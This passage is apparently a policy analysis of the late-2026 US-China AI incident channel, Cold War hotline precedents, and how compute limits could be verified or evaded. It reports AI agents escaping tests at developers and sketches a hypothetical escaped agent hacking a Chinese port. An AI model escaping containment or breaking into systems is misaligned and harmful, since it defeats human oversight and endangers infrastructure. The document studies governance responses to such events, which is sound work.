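Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was largely responsible for the American side of the agreement. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's state visit, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

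The White House published the result late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is seventh on that list. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
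| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Whether the dialogue exists yet | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

Both versions contain little substance, which is the main reason they agree. Neither mentions loss of control, testing or any duty to send a warning.

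The White House also announced that both leaders would use Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text has "AI" throughout. Outside the Trump administration, superintelligence usually means a machine far more capable than any human. An official who took the word literally could therefore conclude that an escaped coding agent was not an "SI incident".

### Whether the November exchange took place

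Yonhap thought the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met and discussed AI, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Neither government is known to have announced a separate session of officials, published an agenda or named anyone who attended. There is no public sign of the technical talks that Bessent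 described, though the Americans could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

There is just as little evidence that the channel works. Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, reported that on 10 November Bessent described it as something the two governments were still setting up. Neither government has since announced an opening, a test or a first message. They may have opened it quietly, since they do not publicise everything they do with hotlines. Even then, an American developer that discovered an AI had escaped would not know whom to tell to get a warning to Beijing.

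### What the Cold War hotlines did

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters, which carried written messages because people mishear and misinterpret speech. Both governments wanted it after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. They signed a memorandum in June 1963, with an annex that specified the cable route and equipment, and the link was running ten weeks later, the same amount of time that has now passed since Xi's visit to Washington.

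The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

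A hotline does not oblige either side to send a message. The United States and the Soviet Union added that duty in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make it harmless. A year later they signed an agreement on incidents at sea, under which naval officers from both sides met regularly to review dangerous encounters between their ships.

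China and the United States have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. These hotlines have often failed when needed. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry complained that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

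The equipment worked in 2023, but Beijing refused the call because it was angry. It had also cancelled military talks the previous summer over the American politician Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. An AI channel that grew out of trade talks could go unused in the next trade dispute for the same reason. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two militaries have promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they evidently don't think the existing links are good enough.

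### Five things the AI channel would need

A hypothetical case shows what the two governments would have to settle. An AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and starts breaking into the computers of a port in Ningbo. Chinese defenders trace the traffic to the United States and suspect an American intelligence agency. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation, as Johnson's did in 1967, if the officials who know about the escape realize they should send it.

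The United States and China would first need a shared definition of an incident. The Americans proposed a threat to national security as the test, but the two sides might argue for hours about whether an incident at a port qualifies. The definition of a control incident that NIST and two other American agencies published in October would be easier to apply because it does not depend on harm, but it would also produce many more messages. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, also argues that the two sides must first agree on what a major risk is and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control.

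The channel also needs someone on duty. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent's department has led the talks, but the Americans who could explain an AI agent's behaviour work at the developers, the safety institute and the National Security Agency. One possible model is the State Department's centre that exchanges messages with Russia about nuclear weapons around the clock. Since 2013, the United States and Russia have also been able to use that link for cyber incidents.

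A time limit for governments to warn each other about AI incidents would have to be short, because an agent can enter many systems in an afternoon. But governments can only share what they know. Anthropic discovered its January break-in more than half a year later, and US federal guidance on such incidents is voluntary. Even if officials promised to warn each other within an hour, the hour would start only when a company told them about the incident. A 15-day reporting deadline like California's would make the promise nearly useless.

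Protecting secrets is harder than it was in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union encrypted their hotline with commercial Norwegian machines so that neither had to reveal its own methods. With AI, the content of the warning is itself sensitive. A full report of an escape like that of OpenAI's models would reveal an unknown software flaw that the other country's hackers could use. A fixed form could avoid most of this problem by covering only when the activity began, which networks it had reached, how to recognise and block it, and whether the developer had stopped it.

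The last element is an agreed response. In October 2016 the United States reportedly used its cyber link to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election. Russia received the message but gave a noncommittal answer. For the port in Ningbo, the two governments could copy the 1971 rule. Washington would have to get the developer to stop the agent and report back, and Beijing would not retaliate for a stated number of hours. Yuyuan Tantian also wants consequences for a government that fails to report, though it is hard to see who would impose them.

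| Element | Example from earlier channels | What the two governments had made public by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon (1971) | The words "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
| Named staff | Nuclear centres with staff on duty day and night | Nothing |
| Time limit | "Immediately" (1971) | Bessent wants prompt warnings; no number of hours |
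| Protection of secrets | Neutral cipher machines (1963) | Nothing |
| Agreed response | Owner must make the weapon harmless (1971) | Nothing |

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

At the meeting on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His wording is close to that of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which China did not join. He did not propose a threshold, an inspection or any other way to ensure human control.

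Trump, by contrast, warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu used the phrase "globalist regulation" in its headline about his remarks, but EconoTimes' *Trump Opposes ‘Globalist Regulation’ of AI at APEC Summit in China* (2026) noted that it was unclear which rules he meant.

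Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already set out the American position in September. He wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Support for a bilateral channel is consistent with opposition to common rules, because the channel lets officials exchange information without restricting American companies, whereas common rules would give other governments a say in what those companies build.

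A private channel between two powers fits less easily with China's position, because its diplomats prefer forums open to every country. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. She replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to China News Service (2026). A two-country channel is also exclusive, which may be why Yuyuan Tantian wants the discussion to include more countries later.

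The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns military AI, and only the American side has reported it. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview he described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, since it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation. Neither version requires that the person be able to stop the operation.

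If China confirmed the agreement, it would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include it, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Chips and copied models

The two governments are trying to talk about safety while each tries to keep the other from getting ahead. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that by the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States had eased the rules for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its rare-earth export controls until November. The United States then introduced new curbs, which analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)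 saw as a test of the improved relationship. Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, and that China was probably many years behind.

These controls give Beijing a reason to bargain over chips whenever the Americans want to discuss safety, as it did in Geneva in 2024. American officials can answer with Dario Amodei's argument that a longer lead gives American companies more room to slow down. But Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times think further curbs will only push Chinese firms to build a complete industry of their own. If they are right, the United States will lose a source of influence over Chinese developers.

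The dispute over copying by distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, is more bitter. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. By May 2026 Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

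This matters for the incident channel because a government that sends a warning admits a failure on its own side. Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says that people are using them in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who reported that a domestic model had escaped its developer would give the United States evidence for further restrictions. An American official would worry about embarrassing companies that the president wants to win the AI race. The two governments could follow aviation's example and promise not to use an alert as grounds for sanctions or export controls, but neither has publicly offered to do so.

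### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of the channel think that the people who would manage a crisis should already know one another. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first emergency. The agreement on incidents at sea shows how this can work. Its regular meetings gave American and Soviet naval officers a routine way to complain about each other's conduct, and most of the meetings still took place during the tense early 1980s.

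Narrow steps have also come shortly before larger ones. Six weeks after the hotline memorandum of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In May 1972 the Americans and Soviets signed the agreement on incidents at sea one day before they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. The smaller agreements may have had no effect on the larger ones, because the same leaders wanted both at the same time. Trump, by contrast, said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

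Critics can cite that remark to argue that a channel does nothing to make an escape less likely, because a warning comes after an agent has escaped. They can also argue that it lets both leaders claim progress on AI safety without asking anything of their companies. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Abiri therefore wants the two governments to next address what developers must do before they release a system.

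The critics are right that the channel doesn't replace limits, but it is less clear that it obstructs them. No evidence suggests that either government was about to accept limits in September and settled for a hotline instead, and the Americans would almost certainly have refused a stricter agreement. The channel would also be useful under any later agreement on limits, because each side would need a way to ask about a suspected breach.

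For now, the greater danger is that the channel exists only on paper. Naming two offices, adopting a one-page form and sending a weekly test message would show that it exists in practice. None of these steps would require Trump to accept global rules or Xi to open a Chinese laboratory to outsiders. California might move sooner than Washington. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could try cooperation first and build trust for others to use later. But a state cannot represent the American military in a crisis. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in December, which the United States will host and Xi intends to attend.

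## Why agreement has stayed weak, and whether it could be stronger

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, and more than 20 other governments had declared that people must keep control of frontier AI. But outside the EU, no two countries had agreed to limit what their developers build.

Weak agreement is commonly explained in four ways: a developer that holds back falls behind those that don't, experts dispute the risk, cheating would be hard to detect, and the American and Chinese governments expect to gain little from binding rules. All four have some truth, but the last explains the most. Verification is more feasible than the third explanation suggests, because a very large training run is difficult to hide. Smaller runs and what a company does with a finished model are much easier to hide.

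### The cost of stopping first

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) called the AI race a collective action problem, because everybody might be better off if all developers stopped, but whoever stops first loses. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

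The remedy for weak agreement depends on what the competitors want. If each side does best by racing while the other pauses, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, only a penalty would persuade it to stop, even if it had proof that its rival had stopped. If each side would rather pause as long as the other does, which they call an assurance game, a reliable way of checking that the other has paused may be enough.

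Company leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game. On 30 November OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But such statements are easy to make, and when the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea of slowing down in September, they did not help work out the details (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

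The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies can exercise restraint despite competition. They also suggest that one company acting alone can't delay for long without losing much of its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. A law that bound every competitor at once would remove this disadvantage, so competition alone can't explain why governments have not passed one.

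### A disputed risk and two reluctant governments

Governments hear conflicting advice about the danger. Scher and colleagues, who consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A finance minister reading the same survey could notice that most respondents put the chance lower.

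This disagreement helps explain why nobody has set a threshold for loss of control. It is a weak reason for having no common duty to report an escaped agent, because officials who disagree about the odds of extinction can still want to know about an escape.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which the London think tank Chatham House published in March, puts more weight on national interests. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home if it wants to. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Most other countries depend on one of the two for advanced AI and worry more about losing access than about safety.

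Donald Trump's speech to the UN in September fits this account. He said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", a few hours before the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the UK as an "honest broker" for global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

The American position could change with American politics. That same week, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless somebody reintroduces it, and Trump could veto it. A treaty would be even harder to pass, since two-thirds of the Senate must approve it.

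### Would a crisis help?

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better-designed summits cannot fix incentives like these. They think rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore, which probably means after a crisis. Although they don't want a crisis, they want governments to prepare for one by drafting treaties in advance, giving safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and setting up back-channels between rivals.

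Chernobyl is one of their examples, and the dates support their argument. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and exactly five months later governments adopted a binding convention on early notification. They could act that quickly partly because experts had already worked out what a notice should contain.

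The break-ins of 2026 tested the argument within months of its publication. Governments again responded quickly, but this time with declarations and an incident channel that has no known staff. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues could still call AI a peripheral concern for decision-makers, but by September 135 leaders were raising it at the UN. American opposition to global rules remained unchanged.

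The break-ins may have been too minor to count as a crisis, since nobody is known to have died and the damage was small. But if a weak response always means that the crisis was too small, no event could prove the theory wrong. Waiting for a bigger shock is also a bad plan for this risk, because the worst kind of loss of control would leave nobody able to learn from it.

Britain has meanwhile tried to move without a catastrophe. On 30 November Burnham said he would use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would rest on four guardrails:

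- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government also announced £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The subject had just become more urgent in the UK because of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that officials suspect AI tools made possible.

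This is more than the deadlock theory predicts from a middle power, but the Compact still needs signatures from the countries that build the models. Krasodomski, who co-wrote the March paper, thinks the UK can lead but needs the support of both the United States and China (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026).

Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* reaches a different conclusion about who should act. He wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations, which takes no position of its own, before the break-ins became public. He thought that Washington appeared to be years away from consensus and that no concrete international agreements existed, so he wanted Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to form a coalition. The companies would share reporting rules and test protocols and pay for an independent research centre on AI security, though he called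 this "decidedly a long shot".

Events have only partly supported the idea. Companies signed joint texts at the White House and in Paris, but Google did not sign the Paris one, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments for common standards. Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may also face antitrust problems. Events have given more support to Goldstein's argument that the one interest the United States and China share is avoiding a disaster neither wants to be blamed for. The incident channel is the kind of modest deal that such an interest can support.

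### A large training run, seen from outside

If two governments agreed to ban training runs that use more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, each would want to know whether the other was cheating. Calculations suggest that they may be able to find out.

An Nvidia H100 chip sustains roughly 4×10^14 operations a second in real training. At that speed, one chip would need 2.5×10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Finishing in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) would require about 29,000 chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, they would cost around $900 million. They would draw about 29 megawatts, as much as more than 20,000 American homes.

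A site that size is hard to overlook because of the equipment needed to remove its heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips of this class. A 10-megawatt facility may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment that is rare on buildings so small. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

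Visibility therefore depends on where negotiators set the threshold, and the thresholds in existing rules and proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. The table assumes the same chips and hundred-day period throughout.

| Operations | Chips | Power | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | Bans that Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre proposed separately in 2025 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | California's SB 53 |
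| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | The EU's presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.29 MW | The ban that Scher and colleagues proposed |

Satellite images could easily show the buildings needed for the first two but would probably not show those for the last two. Even when a building is visible, the images reveal little about the work inside. In 2023 researchers estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Inspectors could use satellite images to choose which sites to visit, but they would still need to visit them.

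### Chips, data centres and cloud accounts

Chip accounting starts at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. With those companies' cooperation, a registry could track each new chip to the data centre where it ends up and reveal missing shipments.

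It would be less effective at finding chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but found the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Much of the remainder could probably be traced, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 of the runs in the example at once.

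A registry also doesn't show what a chip is computing, so checking that requires on-site inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count chips, install cameras and check a log of the chips' work. The inspectors rerun a sample of the logged jobs to see whether the results match. The operator then has to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

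Ruling out a secret run gets harder as sites grow. The run in the example uses 2.9 million chip-days. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days in a hundred days, so inspectors can rule out a secret run by accounting for more than 42% of them. With 500,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 94%. They would also need a computer that both governments trust for the reruns, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

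Inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of chips. In one design, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building. The slow connections are enough for answering customers' questions but far too slow for the groups to train one big model together. The operator would not have to show anyone its code.

Cloud providers could help by checking who their customers are and reporting anyone who rents thousands of chips for months. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers in January 2024. It would catch a start-up or a foreign laboratory that rents its computing openly. A customer that splits the job between several providers and front companies might escape notice, and a developer with its own data centres has no provider to report it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out chips and also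 develop models, so they would be reporting on their own training runs.

### How cheating gets easier

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls to a third each year, a model that now takes 29,000 chips would take about 9,700 after one year, just below the limit of easy detection, and about 1,100 after three. Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would soon have to find computing sites that fit in a room instead of ones that fill a building.

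Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, causes problems sooner. Scher and Thiergart think that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Six such sites, each drawing about 5 megawatts, would be enough for the run in the example. Developers have little reason to accept the inconvenience of splitting a run across sites while large runs are legal, but a ban would give them one.

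Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could deliberately conceal a facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. The example falls within that range, so it might not be visible if a government tried hard to hide it. They also caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

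For loss of control, the worst gap is companies' internal use of their own models. Counting the operations in a training run doesn't show what the company does with the model afterwards. The 2026 break-ins happened in tests, which use far less computing than training a frontier model. Two countries could fully comply with a ban on large training runs, and an agent running on a permitted model could still escape from a laboratory. Checking for that requires monitoring how developers use and contain their models, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

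Scher and Thiergart believe that countries could verify many agreements fairly soon if they allowed enough physical access. Most of the more sophisticated methods need years of research, but human inspectors in data centres can often replace them. Verification is therefore partly a political problem, because physical access is what the United States and China are least willing to grant.

States might still agree to limit what can be seen from a distance. The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and allowed no inspectors, so they applied to launchers, which satellites could see, rather than warheads. A first AI agreement could likewise cover only the largest data centres and leave the rest for later.

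### What happened after the bank crash and the pandemic

Wilkinson and colleagues also studied two disasters with very different sequels, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

The financial crisis led to Basel III. A committee of central banks and bank supervisors had been meeting in Basel since 1975, so it already had people and procedures when Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. By December 2010 it had agreed on standards that called for banks to hold more core capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The minimum rose from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The standards have no legal force of their own, but governments wrote most of them into national rules. Banks still fail, but their capital can now absorb more losses before taxpayers have to cover any.

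AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio used in banking. Bank supervisors could measure capital, and they had the right to examine a bank's books and close the bank. Nobody can yet express control over an AI model as a number, and few regulators have the right to enter an AI laboratory. Finance ministries also wanted bank capital rules because they had just paid for the bailouts, whereas no government has yet had to pay for damage caused by an AI agent that escaped control.

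Cooperation went worse in the pandemic, although governments began with stronger law. The International Health Regulations already bound almost every state, but many governments ignored the World Health Organization's advice on travel restrictions, and rich countries bought up the early vaccines. The organisation's members took until May 2025 to adopt a new pandemic agreement, without the United States. They postponed the hardest part, which covers sharing virus samples and the resulting vaccines.

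An AI escape could be harder to detect than a new virus, because the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs, whereas doctors anywhere can discover a virus. But international coordination should be easier for AI than for pandemics, because most frontier developers answer to just two governments, while nearly every government has to act to stop a pandemic.

The bank supervisors had a numerical standard to enforce, the power to enforce it, and governments that wanted them to. Legal force does not explain why the two cases turned out differently, since the binding regulations failed and the voluntary standards largely worked.

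### Arguments for going slowly

Basel III and the trade in dangerous chemicals both support the case for declarations and voluntary codes as a first step. In 1989 two UN agencies set up a voluntary procedure that let countries refuse imports of hazardous pesticides, and in 1998 governments turned it into the binding Rotterdam Convention. California now requires the kind of AI safety framework that companies first wrote voluntarily. But voluntary norms that became law are easier to remember than the many that didn't, and the nine years between the pesticide procedure and the convention would be a long time in AI.

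An early treaty can also lock in the wrong rule. The naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit battleships but set no limit on the number of cruisers, and they promptly began competing in cruisers. If governments had signed an AI treaty in 2023, they would probably have based its limits on the number of operations in a model's first stage of training. Developers have since made much of their progress in later stages. Scher and colleagues try to allow for this with a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models. Negotiators could also copy the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members can vote to tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty.

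Some opponents go further and argue that global regulation would do more harm than the risk itself. They say it could delay new medicines, protect the leading companies from competitors and give whoever controls the chips great power over everyone else. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but opposes using it as an excuse to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

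Scher and colleagues admit several of these drawbacks. Under their treaty, countries would give up useful AI, risk leaks of secret information and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-class chips, together worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility, and some machine learning research would become illegal. A university department could easily break such a rule.

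Almost any of these sacrifices would be justified if the chance of extinction is around 10%, but hardly any would be if it is one in a million. The objection is much weaker against modest rules. A duty to report an escaped agent within a day or two, for example, seems unlikely to delay any cures.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The proposals for something stronger range from a worldwide halt to a common rulebook.

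| Proposal | Main rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Ban on training above 10^24 operations, monitoring from 10^22 | A forbidden run needs so few chips that it is easy to hide |
| Miotti and Aguirre, separate plans, 2025 | Ban above 10^27, licences from 10^25 | Better algorithms may make permitted models dangerous |
| Sanders bill, September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Applies only to the United States |
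| OpenAI, November 2026 | Limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards proved before each step | Nobody has an agreed way to measure the gap |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Four guardrails on control, openness, checking and public benefit | No stated limit on capability; needs American and Chinese support |

Scher and colleagues have written the most complete treaty text. It would halt AI training above a set number of operations, possibly for decades. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow, so developers could not train another model on that scale. A council starting with the United States and China would run the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Members would pressure countries that stayed out, with sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the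 political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they offer a version that governments could introduce in stages.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning shot. This approach contrasts with preparing for a crisis, but the two are compatible because a draft treaty is useful for both.

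Lawyers and former diplomats have focused on showing that governments could reach stronger agreement. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal work. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) notes that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious disease. Üzümcü has seen rival states admit inspectors, having run the international body that inspects chemical weapons sites.

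Many people who want a new agency have the IAEA in mind. Goldstein recalls that Sam Altman said in 2024 that he found the idea of a similar agency for advanced AI compelling. IAEA inspectors keep track of nuclear material at sites that states have declared. Most states accept these inspections under a bargain that also promises them access to civilian nuclear technology.

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that an AI version was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. He is right about models, since anyone who has the weights can copy them in hours. Chips are more like uranium, because they are physical goods that few companies can make. An agency that tracked chips is therefore easier to imagine than one that tracked models. It too would have to offer countries something in return for accepting inspection,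 perhaps guaranteed access to computing, as Scher and colleagues also suggest.

Such an agency could not do its job when it opened unless technical work had begun years earlier. Scher and Thiergart's list of that work includes tamper-proof hardware for chips, computing centres that rival governments both trust, and better protection for model weights. They estimate that one kind of secure add-on for existing chips would take less than two years to design and test. Governments can fund this research before they agree on any limits. If they don't, a later American or Chinese leader who wants a treaty may have no way to verify compliance.
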